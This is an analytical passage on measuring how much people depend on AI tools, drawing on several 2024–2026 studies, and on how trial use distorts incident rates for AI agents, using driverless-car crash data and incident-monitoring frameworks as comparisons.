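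The model also wrote workflows for how a person would do four short programming tasks that real people had already done. Its workflows resembled the real ones for the same task more than those for the other tasks. This test is easy to pass because descriptions of the same task share a lot of vocabulary. It also doesn't check the number of steps, which determines the score.

Repeating the calculation with a smaller model, or with some of the steps reworded, barely changed the scores. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the assisted steps with their human alternatives, the average score fell by 12.9%. It was almost certain to fall, because the replacement raises *n* and leaves *m* unchanged. These checks show that the calculation is consistent, but the model could still be wrong about how people would work without AI.

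The formula also gives every step equal weight, so renaming a button could count as much as finding out why a payment fails. And the score changes with how finely the model divides the alternative into steps. If it had listed eight and six human steps for the developer's web page instead of four and three, *m* would be 18 and her score would be 0.67, even though her work was the same. The researchers tell the model to match the level of detail in the surrounding steps, but they acknowledge that the level of detail may vary.

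Using an average person as the comparison ignores differences in users' skill. A bookkeeper with 20 years' experience and a trainee who has never prepared an invoice would get the same score for handing the same invoices to the agent, though only the trainee would be stuck without it. Trial use could also score highly, as with the estimates of time saved by Perplexity's Computer, because the model would list work that nobody would otherwise have done.

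### Developers with one hour or four

To test the score, Padmakumar and colleagues hired 40 experienced freelance developers in the United States to build one of four small web applications, such as a timer for work breaks or a recipe finder. They could use any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research found that people rely on tools more under time pressure, so a valid measure of reliance should be higher in the one-hour group.

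In the table, *p* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the time limit had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if *p* is below 0.05.

| Measure | One hour | Four hours | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Share of steps that involved AI | 16.4% | 9.7% | 0.03 |
| Share of AI code kept in the final program | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
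| Self-reported mental effort, out of 7 | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |

The number of times people turned to AI didn't distinguish the groups either, so dashboards that count actions may miss the same difference. Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that their score is more sensitive than the older measures.

The experiment is too small to show that the offloading score is the better measure. The share of AI code kept nearly tripled, a larger proportional rise than the offloading score's. With 20 people in each group, a few unusual participants could move either result across the 0.05 significance threshold. The researchers would need to compare the two measures directly in a larger sample. The share of AI code kept was also hard to calculate, because software had to work out from typing and pasting which lines came from AI. A more accurate count might have separated the groups as well as the offloading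 score did.

The second row of the table also weakens the case for the new score, because the plain share of steps involving AI passed the same test and can be calculated without imagining a hypothetical case. Both groups used AI in almost the same number of steps, an average of 17 with one hour and 18 with four. The four-hour group did more by hand, 157 steps compared with 132. The higher scores under time pressure may therefore mostly reflect people skipping manual work, such as extra testing, rather than handing more of it to AI.

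The offloading score is still worth developing, because it at least takes into account what the work would have involved without AI. But it will be hard to use widely because it depends on screen recordings. These may contain client names, passwords and private messages, and few employers could justify collecting them from everyone for months. An agent that runs on a server overnight would also leave almost nothing on screen to record. A company could instead record a few dozen volunteers for a week and find out which of its ordinary usage statistics best predicts their scores.

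### Letting people choose whether to delegate

Another approach is to give people two ways of doing the same thing and see which they choose. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) had 73 undergraduates do 16 small tasks on a website for managing posts and user accounts. Each task involved creating, reading, updating or deleting something. One group used only the website's menus and forms. A second group could use these or ask an AI assistant to carry out the task. A third group had the same two options, but the researchers told them to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

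| | Menus and forms only | Free choice | Told to rely on the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 25 | 25 |
| Average clicks per task | 10.0 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| Average time per task | 48.2 seconds | 51.9 seconds | 46.6 seconds |

Dizon and colleagues expected participants to keep the riskier operations for themselves but found no clear sign of this. Participants sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages per deletion and 0.25 per update. How often they used the assistant depended much more on the person than on the type of operation, with differences between people accounting for about half of the variation. Some used it for many tasks and others hardly at all, even among those told to rely on it.

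The finding about risk probably won't carry over to real work, because nothing bad happened if the assistant deleted the wrong record from a test website. Counting messages is a rough way to measure delegation, as Dizon and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the reading tasks, such as counting users of a given nationality, are also closer to asking for information than to handing over work.

Students who delegated saved themselves some clicking, but the group without the assistant took about as long as everyone else, so there is no sign that losing the assistant would have slowed the delegators down. A log from the free-choice group alone would have shown people repeatedly choosing to delegate, which an analyst could easily have mistaken for dependence. The times aren't a complete test, since a task also ended if a participant gave up on it.

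The tasks took less than a minute by hand, so an assistant could save little time. The same design would be more informative with longer work like the accountant's month-end close. Researchers could let people choose whether to use the agent for two months, then remove it for a random half of them in the third.

### What stops during an outage

Outages take AI tools away from people without anyone having to volunteer for a study. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers of AI and related services in 2025 and 2026, and used it to study people who write trading bots for Ethereum, a blockchain. These bots make money, for example, by buying a currency on one exchange and selling it for slightly more on another. Ethereum suits the study because it publicly records when someone releases a new trading program and when existing programs trade.

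Wu estimated what happens around an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, compared with ordinary days.

| Activity | Rate relative to normal | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts releasing a new trading program, day of the outage | 0.67 | 0.49–0.92 |
| The same, one day later | 0.82 | 0.57–1.17 |
| The same, two days later | 0.66 | 0.51–0.86 |
| The same, three days later | 1.23 | 0.90–1.69 |
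| Accounts releasing any lasting program, most of them unrelated to trading, day of the outage | 0.94 | 0.84–1.05 |

Existing bots kept running during outages. In a separate hour-by-hour analysis, trades that exploit price differences ran at 0.99 of their normal rate. Wu concludes that developers depend on AI to write and test trading programs, but the programs don't need it to run. The second dip could come from work that the outage interrupted at an earlier stage, and the rise on the third day could come from people finishing that work, although the interval for that day is also consistent with no change.

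Provider outages give some of the best evidence of dependence available, because developers don't choose when they happen and the blockchain includes everyone, not just people who agreed to join a study. They also show that the same people stopped one kind of work and continued another, which a count of tokens couldn't have shown.

The numbers behind this result are small, though. Wu identified 2,892 new trading programs over 768 days, or fewer than four a day, so a fall of a third means roughly one fewer a day. When Wu compared outages with the same hours on nearby days, the fall was smaller and could have been due to chance. Results on Base, a cheaper blockchain, were also weaker. Liquidations, in which bots repay part of a risky loan in exchange for discounted collateral, did drop sharply during outages, and Wu couldn't explain why. If outages happened to coincide with quiet markets, developers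 would also have had less reason to release new programs, but the steady rate of other trades counts against that explanation.

The blockchain doesn't record who uses AI either. If only half of these developers used the affected provider and the rest worked as usual, an overall fall of a third would mean the users' releases fell by two-thirds. Some users may also have switched to a competitor, in which case the figures understate how much these developers depend on AI in general.

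An outage doesn't always slow people down. Wu cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned its methods. Logs from before the outage would have shown heavy use, even though the staff could manage without the assistant, at least for a while.

A short outage mainly tests whether people can wait. A developer who sees that the service will be back by evening may sensibly wait for it, even if she could write the program by hand. Timing also matters, since a bookkeeper who doesn't use the tool on Tuesdays wouldn't notice a Tuesday outage.

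### Four days without a chatbot

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten people in South Korea to work for four days without ChatGPT or similar tools. Six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and a private English teacher. The researchers selected all of them for frequent use and signs of dependence.

 The participants wrote in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use AI, producing 200 entries, and gave interviews afterwards.

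Some participants put tasks off until the four days were over, and others dropped them. A graduate student who normally had ChatGPT correct English emails to a professor decided that the emails didn't have to be perfect. The English teacher worked overtime or rearranged the schedule because finding materials took longer than expected. Some hesitated to ask colleagues for help because they didn't want to be a burden, though two who did ask found people more helpful than AI.

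A usage log leaves out these effects, which show why output alone is a poor test of dependence. The student still sent the emails, so a count of messages would have shown no change. But there was no comparison group, and people who know a tool will return on Friday can postpone work they would otherwise have to do. Participants also mostly gave up advice, searching and editing rather than delegation to agents.

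One participant said she wouldn't have joined if a coding assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. The people who depend most on AI therefore have the strongest reason to avoid a study like this. The same problem affected a much larger experiment with professional developers.

### When developers won't give up AI

In early 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers list tasks they planned to do, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR started a second experiment that August with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the results had become unreliable, largely because many developers didn't want to work without AI.

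| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

More developers than before declined to take part. Of those who did, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

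When developers hold back tasks, they can hide almost the entire effect of AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take five hours each with or without AI, and the other two each take two hours with AI and 20 without. All ten would take 44 hours with AI and 80 hours without, a saving of 45%. If she submits only the first eight, the experiment will show no saving. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason, but adds that the problem seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks.

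Even in the first experiment, one participant did not submit tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, as they recall in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*.

To study dependence, METR could ask developers to list all their tasks before deciding which to submit, and then compare the two lists. The withheld tasks would show where developers think they need AI most.

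However, The Next Web's headline, *Developers won't work without AI anymore*, overstates the evidence. All 57 participants agreed to a study in which they might have to work without AI, and most of those surveyed may not have withheld any tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which it thinks contributed to the reluctance, so some developers who refused might have accepted at the old rate.

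### Preference, habit and ability

People can be unwilling to work without AI for quite different reasons.

| Reason | What happens without the tool | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | The person can do the task but finds it slow or unpleasant | Offer more money and see whether they agree |
| Habit | The person keeps reaching for the tool and struggles at first | See whether the difficulty fades after a few weeks |
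| Lost ability | The person does worse than before they had the tool | Test them without it, alongside similar people who never used it |
| Ability never learned | The person can't do the task and never could | Look at what they did before the tool existed |

The developer who avoided 20-hour tasks knew how to do them without AI but reasonably preferred not to. That developer still depended heavily on AI, since working without it would add 18 hours per task. Varying the pay at random would measure how strong such preferences are. If most developers would give up AI for an extra $20 an hour, they depend on it much less than if they turned down an extra $200.

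Oh and colleagues found signs of several of these at once. Participants compared going without AI to losing a dishwasher or a car, which suggests convenience and habit. One described themself as a developer "who can't even catch a bug" after a long time copying code back and forth without fully understanding it. This participant could have lost the skill or, as a junior developer, never had time to learn it. Social pressure also played a part, since one student's professor had said to use AI to get paperwork over with. Nobody tested what the participants could do, so their comments about ability only show what they believed.

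The offloading score doesn't distinguish between reasons for using AI either. After the experiment, Padmakumar and colleagues looked at seven people with high scores who understood little of the code they submitted. Four said they knew how to do the work but used AI out of habit or to finish faster. Among 11 people with moderate or high scores who understood their code well, five had used AI for features they didn't know how to build. Without AI, the first four would probably have finished late, while the other five might have had to leave features out.

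To find out whether using AI has reduced people's ability, researchers need to test everyone without it, including those who never had it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) randomly assigns students to study with or without AI, and about a week later all of them take a test and write an essay without it. If the students who had AI do worse, they learned less, but a single session is too short to show professionals losing skills they already have.

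People can also perform worse when a tool is removed even if they have lost no skill. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 students did creative tasks for seven days, some with ChatGPT and some alone. Those using ChatGPT were more creative while they had it. After it was removed, their ideas remained more alike than those of the students who had worked alone, but their creativity returned to its earlier level and did not fall below it. They had depended on ChatGPT only for the improvement.

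### What people report and what logs record

People's own estimates of how they would manage without AI may be unreliable, although collecting them would be much cheaper than running an experiment. Fortune reported that the 16 developers in METR's first experiment expected AI to speed them up. Afterwards they still believed that it had made them about 20% faster, although their tasks had taken 19% longer.

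*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared what developers do with what they report. JetBrains, which makes programming software, supplied logs from 800 devices for the two years ending in October 2024. The company's AI assistant had been used at least once a month from April 2024 on half of the devices, and never on the other half. The researchers also surveyed 62 developers who used AI tools.

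| Topic | What developers reported | Monthly trend in the logs, AI users | Monthly trend in the logs, non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 82% said it had increased | 587 more characters typed | 75 more characters typed |
| Editing their own code | 44% said more often, 50% no change | 102 more deletions | 8 more deletions |
| Switching between tasks | 26% said more often, 21% less often, 53% no change | 6 more switches back to the programming window | 8 fewer switches |

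Deletions by AI users were rising much faster than those by non-users, but half of the developers surveyed had noticed no change in how often they edited their code. Sergeyuk and colleagues suggest that AI changes work in ways people don't notice.

That may be right, but the survey and the logs covered different people, so the study can't show that anyone misjudged their own behaviour. The two sources also measured different things. A developer who switches to a browser to ask ChatGPT a question adds a switch to the log, but may not feel that she has changed tasks. Some of the "non-users" probably used other AI tools, since 42 of the 62 developers in the survey used ChatGPT and only 23 used the JetBrains assistant.

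The survey also asked about reliance, and 61% of respondents said theirs had increased since they first adopted AI tools. The logs can't be used to check this. The amount of typing is an especially poor measure of reliance, because a developer who hands whole features to an agent should type less. The logs end before such agents were common, and typing measured today might fall as reliance rises.

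A better experiment would question people and also log their work. Before a planned switch-off, an employer could ask each person to predict which tasks would stop, which would take longer and by how much. A bookkeeper might predict that she would need all of Friday to prepare the invoices. After one Friday without the agent, the employer could compare her prediction with the hours she worked and the number of invoices that went out late. If predictions were fairly accurate across the firm, the employer could use a short questionnaire next time instead of switching off the agents.

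## Incident rates: how trial use changes the apparent risk of agents

If an agent emails the wrong person 50 times in a month, it may be careless or it may be sending a billion emails. Its incident rate, the number of incidents divided by the amount of use, would distinguish these cases, but the rate depends heavily on which use is counted. Researchers who study driverless cars face a simpler version of this choice and have much better data.

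### Crashes, disengagements and miles

California has required companies that test automated cars on public roads to report each disengagement, a moment when the software gives up control or the test driver takes over. Companies choose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies, as Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. Disengagements per mile are therefore an unreliable way to rank the cars by safety. A company that tests in central San Francisco will probably have more disengagements than one that tests in a quiet suburb, even if its software is better.

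The reports also cover only testing, since companies don't have to report disengagements by cars operating under deployment permits, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California*. A company's record could therefore get worse when it moves its most reliable cars from testing into paid service. California updated its rules in April 2026 (California State Assembly, 2026), and *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the updated rules focus on new measures such as system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking.

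A different problem with crash counts is that they don't account for how far the cars drive. Since 2021, US federal rules have required companies to report crashes involving automated cars, but not the cars' mileage or whether a person was driving. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a road safety organisation, reviewed the reports for 2021 to 2024. It judged that a person would probably have reported 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads to the police. Of the crashes in that 22%, 89 involved Waymo, 50 Cruise and 10 Zoox. Waymo may have had the most simply because it drove the most. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate for the others.

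An incident rate has to count incidents and measure exposure over the same use. Of Waymo's 89 crashes, 64 happened with no human driver, over about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, according to Smart Cities Dive. IIHS left out the other 25 crashes. Including them would have inflated Waymo's rate to 1.78, because the 50 million miles exclude those driven under human supervision.

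An earlier study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2023), calculated a crash rate by dividing Waymo's crashes by 7.14 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Waymo has since published figures up to June 2026.

| Driverless miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | Difference |
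|---|---|---|---|
| 7.14 million, to October 2023 | 0.6 | 2.80 | About −80% |
| 271.3 million, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first result rested on only about four injury crashes in 7.14 million miles. That count is consistent with a true rate of about 0.15 to 1.4 per million miles, still well below the human rate. But serious injuries are much rarer, and the distance was far too short to compare them. With 38 times the mileage, Waymo now reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had.

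The human rate in the table rose by a third, probably because Waymo has expanded and now adjusts the comparison for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so an automated car that was exactly as safe as a human driver would look more than three times safer in Phoenix than in San Francisco.

Lin and colleagues note that operators often hold the best data for evaluating their own systems but also have an interest in the result. For Waymo, an independent check by IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, although IIHS relied on mileage that Waymo supplied. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but its crash rate per mile fell.

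Miles are a good denominator for driverless-car incident rates partly because the risk of a trip depends little on why someone is taking it. A tourist who takes a driverless taxi out of curiosity passes through the same junctions as a commuter and faces about the same risk. With agents, the risk depends much more on why someone is using one.

### How trials dilute the rate

Suppose that people use an agent either for trials or for tasks they delegate as part of their real work. Let *d* be the share of tasks that are delegated and *q* the average number of incidents per delegated task. If trials never cause incidents, then:

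observed rate = *d* × *q*

If people delegate 20% of one million tasks, and there is one incident per 1,000 delegated tasks, there will be 200 incidents. Dividing by all million tasks gives 0.2 per 1,000, a fifth of the true risk in delegated work. The observed rate can also move in the wrong direction:

| Situation | All tasks | Share delegated | Incidents per 1,000 delegated tasks | Total incidents | Observed incidents per 1,000 tasks |
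|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 20% | 1 | 200 | 0.2 |
| More delegation, safer agent | 1 million | 60% | 0.5 | 300 | 0.3 |
| Rush of trials, riskier agent | 3 million | 10% | 2 | 600 | 0.2 |

When people delegate more work to a safer agent, the observed incident rate rises by 50%, even though each delegated task is half as risky. When a rush of curious users coincides with a riskier agent, each delegated task is twice as risky and incidents triple, but the observed rate stays the same.

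When an agent's novelty wears off, the drop in trial use could cause a false alarm about safety. ChatGPT Agent's weekly users fell from four million to under one million within months. Suppose that 800,000 people delegated one real task a week throughout, everyone else ran one trial a week, and only the real tasks led to incidents. As the total fell from four million to one million users, real tasks would rise from 20% to 80% of use, and the observed incident rate would quadruple. If OpenAI had released an update during that time, its safety team might blame the update for the higher rate, even though incidents were no more frequent than before.

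How much this matters depends on how common trials are. Perplexity's researchers classified about 6% of Computer queries as exploring what the product could do. If that were the true share of trials, dividing by all queries would make the incident rate only 6% too low, but the true share is probably higher.

### Sorting delegated tasks from trials

Software can label each task and exclude the trials, but even a fairly accurate classifier can leave many trials in the denominator when they outnumber delegated tasks.

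The table starts with 200,000 delegated tasks and 800,000 trials. Suppose the software correctly labels 90% of the delegated tasks but also labels 20% of the trials as delegated. It then counts 180,000 + 160,000 = 340,000 delegated tasks. Dividing all 200 incidents by this number gives 0.59 per 1,000, when the true rate is 1. A 20% error rate isn't especially pessimistic, since the model that labelled complaints in the SWE-chat coding sessions was wrong about 21% of the time.

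| Delegated tasks labelled correctly | Trials labelled as delegated | Denominator | Incidents per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 340,000 | 0.59 |
| 100% | 20% | 360,000 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 5% | 220,000 | 0.91 |
| 100% | 0% | 200,000 | 1.00 |

Finding every delegated task makes the estimate slightly worse unless the software also excludes more trials, because the delegated tasks it used to miss partly offset the trials it wrongly included.

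An analyst who knows the error rates can correct for them, as epidemiologists do when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

delegated tasks = (tasks labelled delegated − share of trials mislabelled × all tasks) ÷ (share of delegated tasks caught − share of trials mislabelled)

In the example, this is (340,000 − 200,000) ÷ (0.9 − 0.2), which gives the correct 200,000. To learn the error rates, someone would have to ask a sample of users what their tasks were for. The correction is sensitive to mistakes in those rates. If the analyst thinks the software mislabels 15% of trials, the estimated incident rate is 0.79 per 1,000, compared with 1.44 if the analyst thinks it is 25%. The error rates may also change after a heavily advertised release, because the new trials could look quite different from the old ones.

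All this assumes that incidents don't affect the labels, but they might. If an agent deletes a folder and the user gives up, the short, abandoned session could look like a trial. An analyst who counts incidents only in tasks labelled as delegated would then miss the deletion. Investigating incidents could cause the opposite error. An overseer may learn that the task behind an incident was part of someone's job and relabel it, while thousands of similar tasks that went well keep the label "trial".

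### When there have been no incidents

Trials are especially misleading when nothing has gone wrong yet. If each task has a probability *p* of causing an incident, the chance of completing *n* tasks without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest risk that would still give at least a 5% chance of such a clean record is approximately:

95% upper bound = 3 ÷ *n*

If a company completes 3,000 tasks without an incident and all of them are real work, it can be fairly confident that the risk is below 1 in 1,000. If only 300 of them are real work, the bound for real work is 1 in 100. Staff could lower the apparent bound to 1 in 10,000 by adding 27,000 incident-free trial tasks, such as planning imaginary holidays, but the company would learn nothing more about the risk to clients.

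Waymo's figures show how much the amount of relevant use matters. The company reports no crashes causing serious injury or death in either Los Angeles or Atlanta. In Los Angeles, its cars had driven 67.1 million miles, so the upper bound on their rate is about 0.045 such crashes per million miles, less than a third of the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, they had driven only 8.6 million miles, so the bound is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. The absence of such crashes in Atlanta therefore doesn't by itself show that Waymo is safer than human drivers there.

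The rule also assumes that someone notices every incident. If people notice only half of them, the bound doubles to 6 ÷ *n*. It assumes too that tasks fail independently, but agents' tasks often don't. If the bookkeeper's agent misreads an exchange rate, it could get every invoice in kroner wrong that Friday, so ten correct invoices in one batch are weaker evidence than ten from different weeks.

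### Trials that can cause damage

Some trials are dangerous. A person trying an agent for the first time may connect it to their real inbox just to see whether it can tidy up old messages. If trials cause *t* incidents per task on average, the formula becomes:

observed rate = (*d* × *q*) + ((1 − *d*) × *t*)

Suppose that 5% of the 800,000 trials give the agent access to live accounts or files, and that these 40,000 trials cause three incidents per 1,000. They add 120 incidents to the 200 from delegated work. An overseer who leaves trials out of the denominator but counts their incidents would calculate 320 ÷ 200,000, or 1.6 per 1,000, which is too high for delegated work. Leaving out both the trials and their incidents gives the correct rate of 1 per 1,000, but ignores more than a third of the incidents.

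It would be better to keep every task in which the agent could do damage, whatever the person's reason for using it. If all the delegated tasks also had live access, that would leave 240,000 tasks and a rate of 1.33. The overseer could then report separate rates for delegated work and live trials, because a high rate in live trials might justify giving new users a practice inbox, while a high rate in delegated work might require a change to the agent.

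Novices could be at more risk because they don't yet know which permissions to withhold or which mistakes the agent tends to make. But they may also watch the agent more closely, since new Claude Code users let it act without approval about half as often as the most experienced users do. These approval rates measure supervision rather than harm, so they don't show whether novices have more incidents.

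### Choosing the denominator

The right denominator depends on the kind of incident.

| Incident | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|
| The agent sends a message to the wrong person | Messages the agent sends to real people |
| The agent deletes a file that someone needs | Tasks in which the agent can change real files |
| Someone acts on a wrong figure | Results that people put to use |
| Work stops because the agent is unavailable | People who depend on the agent × hours of outage |

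An overseer can often get the first two denominators from the agent's permissions and actions, without knowing whether anyone relies on it. The other two require evidence of reliance, because a wrong figure can't harm someone who never uses it, and an outage does little harm to someone who was only experimenting.

Software records an agent's individual actions automatically, which makes them easy to count, but the rate of mistakes per action or per token can fall without any benefit to clients. For example, if a new model takes 60 tool calls to prepare an invoice instead of 30, and makes the same number of mistakes per invoice, its rate of mistakes per call halves.

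Estimates of use from public data can also count people who are only curious. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) needed a denominator for harm from deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. It used the number of stars on eight GitHub projects that make deepfake software, halving the weight of each star every 24 months. This is a sensible use of limited data, and the paper acknowledges that such proxies are imperfect. But stars can include people who found a project interesting and never installed it, and may miss frequent users such as criminal gangs.

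When there is no good denominator, it may be possible to compare the mix of incidents instead. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for driverless cars from several companies, most of which don't publish their mileage. If crashes at junctions fall as a share of all crashes, their rate has fallen faster than the overall rate, or risen more slowly. An overseer of agents could similarly check whether misdirected emails are becoming a smaller share of incidents. Harmless trials wouldn't affect the answer, because they add no incidents, but the overseer still couldn't tell whether the agent had become safer overall.

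### A framework for monitoring incidents

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, set out a way to separate a more harmful AI system from one that more people are using. Their framework starts with a question in four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. For the bookkeeper's kind of work, the parts could be:

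| Part | Example for agents |
|---|---|
| Subject | Invoices at small accounting firms |
| Opportunity | An agent prepared the invoice and a client received it |
| Risk event | The invoice had the wrong amount or went to the wrong client |
| Timeframe | Each quarter |

Researchers could measure incidents at small accounting firms by counting, each quarter, how many of the invoices that an agent prepared and a client received had the wrong amount or went to the wrong client. Counting only invoices that clients received excludes most trial use without anyone having to guess what users intended. If a bookkeeper spends her first month preparing trial invoices that no client receives, those invoices don't count.

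The analyst then estimates both the harm and the opportunity for harm in two successive periods. Mengesha and colleagues sort the evidence into four tiers. Tier 1 is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, Tier 2 combines partial sources, and Tier 3 is a plausible range suggested by experts. At Tier 4, the analyst gives no estimate, because the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree. The weaker of the harm and opportunity estimates determines the confidence in the result.

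A single firm's accounts could give a Tier 1 count of the invoices. The errors would be harder to count. Corrected invoices and complaints would reveal some, but clients may pay a wrong amount without noticing. For a whole country, both counts would probably be Tier 2 at best.

The two trends place each question in one of four categories:

| | Opportunity for harm is growing | Opportunity for harm is shrinking |
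|---|---|---|
| **Harm per opportunity is rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per opportunity is falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

If the evidence can't establish both trends, the question is "unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues recommend urgent attention for escalating harms, and continued monitoring for mitigating ones in case the safeguards fail. They warn that the category doesn't show how large the harm is. A mitigating harm may still be large and growing, because use can increase faster than each use becomes safer.

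Dividing incidents by all tasks instead of delegated tasks can reverse the category. In the earlier example where people delegate more work to a safer agent, delegated tasks triple and the risk of each one halves, so the true category is mitigating. If the analyst divides by all tasks, use appears flat and the rate appears to rise by half, which the basic grid classifies as escalating. In the example with a rush of trials and a riskier agent, the true category is escalating, but dividing by all tasks makes use appear to triple at a constant rate, which the grid classifies as mitigating. A more cautious version of the framework that allows for uncertainty would treat both results as unclassifiable because one trend in each is flat, so it would avoid the wrong category without identifying the right one.

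### Two tests of the framework

Mengesha and colleagues apply the framework to conversations in which US users seek support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimate that these conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million but fell as a share of the total from 60% to about 33%. The framework classifies the harm as mitigating, but with a weight of only 58.6% on that category because the estimates are uncertain.

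Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of harmful responses by multiplying the number of conversations by OpenAI's figures for how often its models respond badly, so the two estimates aren't independent. The fall from 60% to 33% comes entirely from OpenAI's test results, and counting the conversations adds no evidence that chatbots became safer. OpenAI also tested its models on especially challenging conversations, so the true failure rates may have been lower in both years.

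The evidence is better for driverless cars. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 crashes per million miles. The framework puts 91% of the weight on "mitigating". The 187 million figure depends partly on a guess about Waymo's share of all automated driving. One source implies 49% and another 68%, so the estimate uses the average. Using only one source would give a 2025 rate of roughly 4.4 or 7.5, still below the 2024 rate.

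A change in the reporting rules is more worrying. IIHS explains that a 2025 amendment raised the amount of damage a crash had to cause before companies had to report it. Until then, they had to report incidents as small as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Part of the fall may therefore come from companies no longer reporting minor scrapes. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than absolute numbers because stable biases cancel out, but a rule change alters the bias. Incident rates for agents could show a similar false improvement if a company stopped logging mistakes that users corrected themselves.

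### The insurers' index

Insurers need incident rates to set prices. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), written by a group from insurers, AI companies and universities, looks for an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile. It combines several public records into one index of incidents and another of use, each starting at 1 in 2023.

| Incident index | Usage index |
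|---|---|
| Generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database, mostly from press reports | Monthly users of Google's Gemini |
| OpenAI's content moderation and child safety reports | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
| Anthropic's account bans and child safety reports | Daily messages to ChatGPT |
| Lawsuits involving generative AI | Tokens processed by AI models |
| | Companies' spending on access to AI models, counted twice |

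Trout and colleagues counted company spending twice because the other usage figures mostly reflect consumers. By 2025, the incident index had risen to 3.77 and the usage index to 19.26. The ratio of incidents to use had therefore fallen by about 80%, which they interpret as a sign that AI is becoming more reliable per unit of use.

They tested this by leaving out one series at a time, and the ratio still fell by 69% to 89%. Leaving out two at a time reversed the trend in only one of 36 combinations, which removed both press reports and lawsuits and left mostly incomplete company data. So the result doesn't depend on any single source. But these tests can't detect a fault that the usage series share. If all the usage series grow faster than the opportunity for harm, the ratio will fall whichever one is left out.

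There are good reasons to suspect such a fault. Reasoning models can use far more tokens for a slightly better answer, Google runs AI on every search, and a person counted as a monthly user may have asked only one question. Spending on AI models is the closest measure of real work, but it can also pay for experiments and padded token counts. But people have also been giving AI more consequential work, which would increase the opportunity for harm per user. It is therefore hard to say whether the true rate fell by more or less than 80%.

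The closest match between incidents and use comes from OpenAI alone. Between 2024 and 2025, its moderation actions and reports rose 5.1-fold while daily messages rose 5.8-fold, so the ratio of incidents to messages fell by about 12%. The combined index fell by an average of 56% a year. The OpenAI comparison is also biased, because better detection can increase moderation actions even if users behave no worse. Still, the gap between the two declines suggests that much of the larger one could come from comparing incidents in one place with use in another.

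Trout and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They have only three years of data, with some 2023 figures missing, and they say the incident index has weak construct validity. The index combines harms that happened, harms that companies prevented, and lawsuits that may fail. They also suspect that the press covers a shrinking share of incidents as AI becomes routine, which would make the ratio fall too fast. They argue that counting prevented harms makes their conclusion more cautious. That is true only if prevented harms grew faster than the rest, because if they stayed a constant share of the index, their effect would cancel out when each series is scaled to start at 1.

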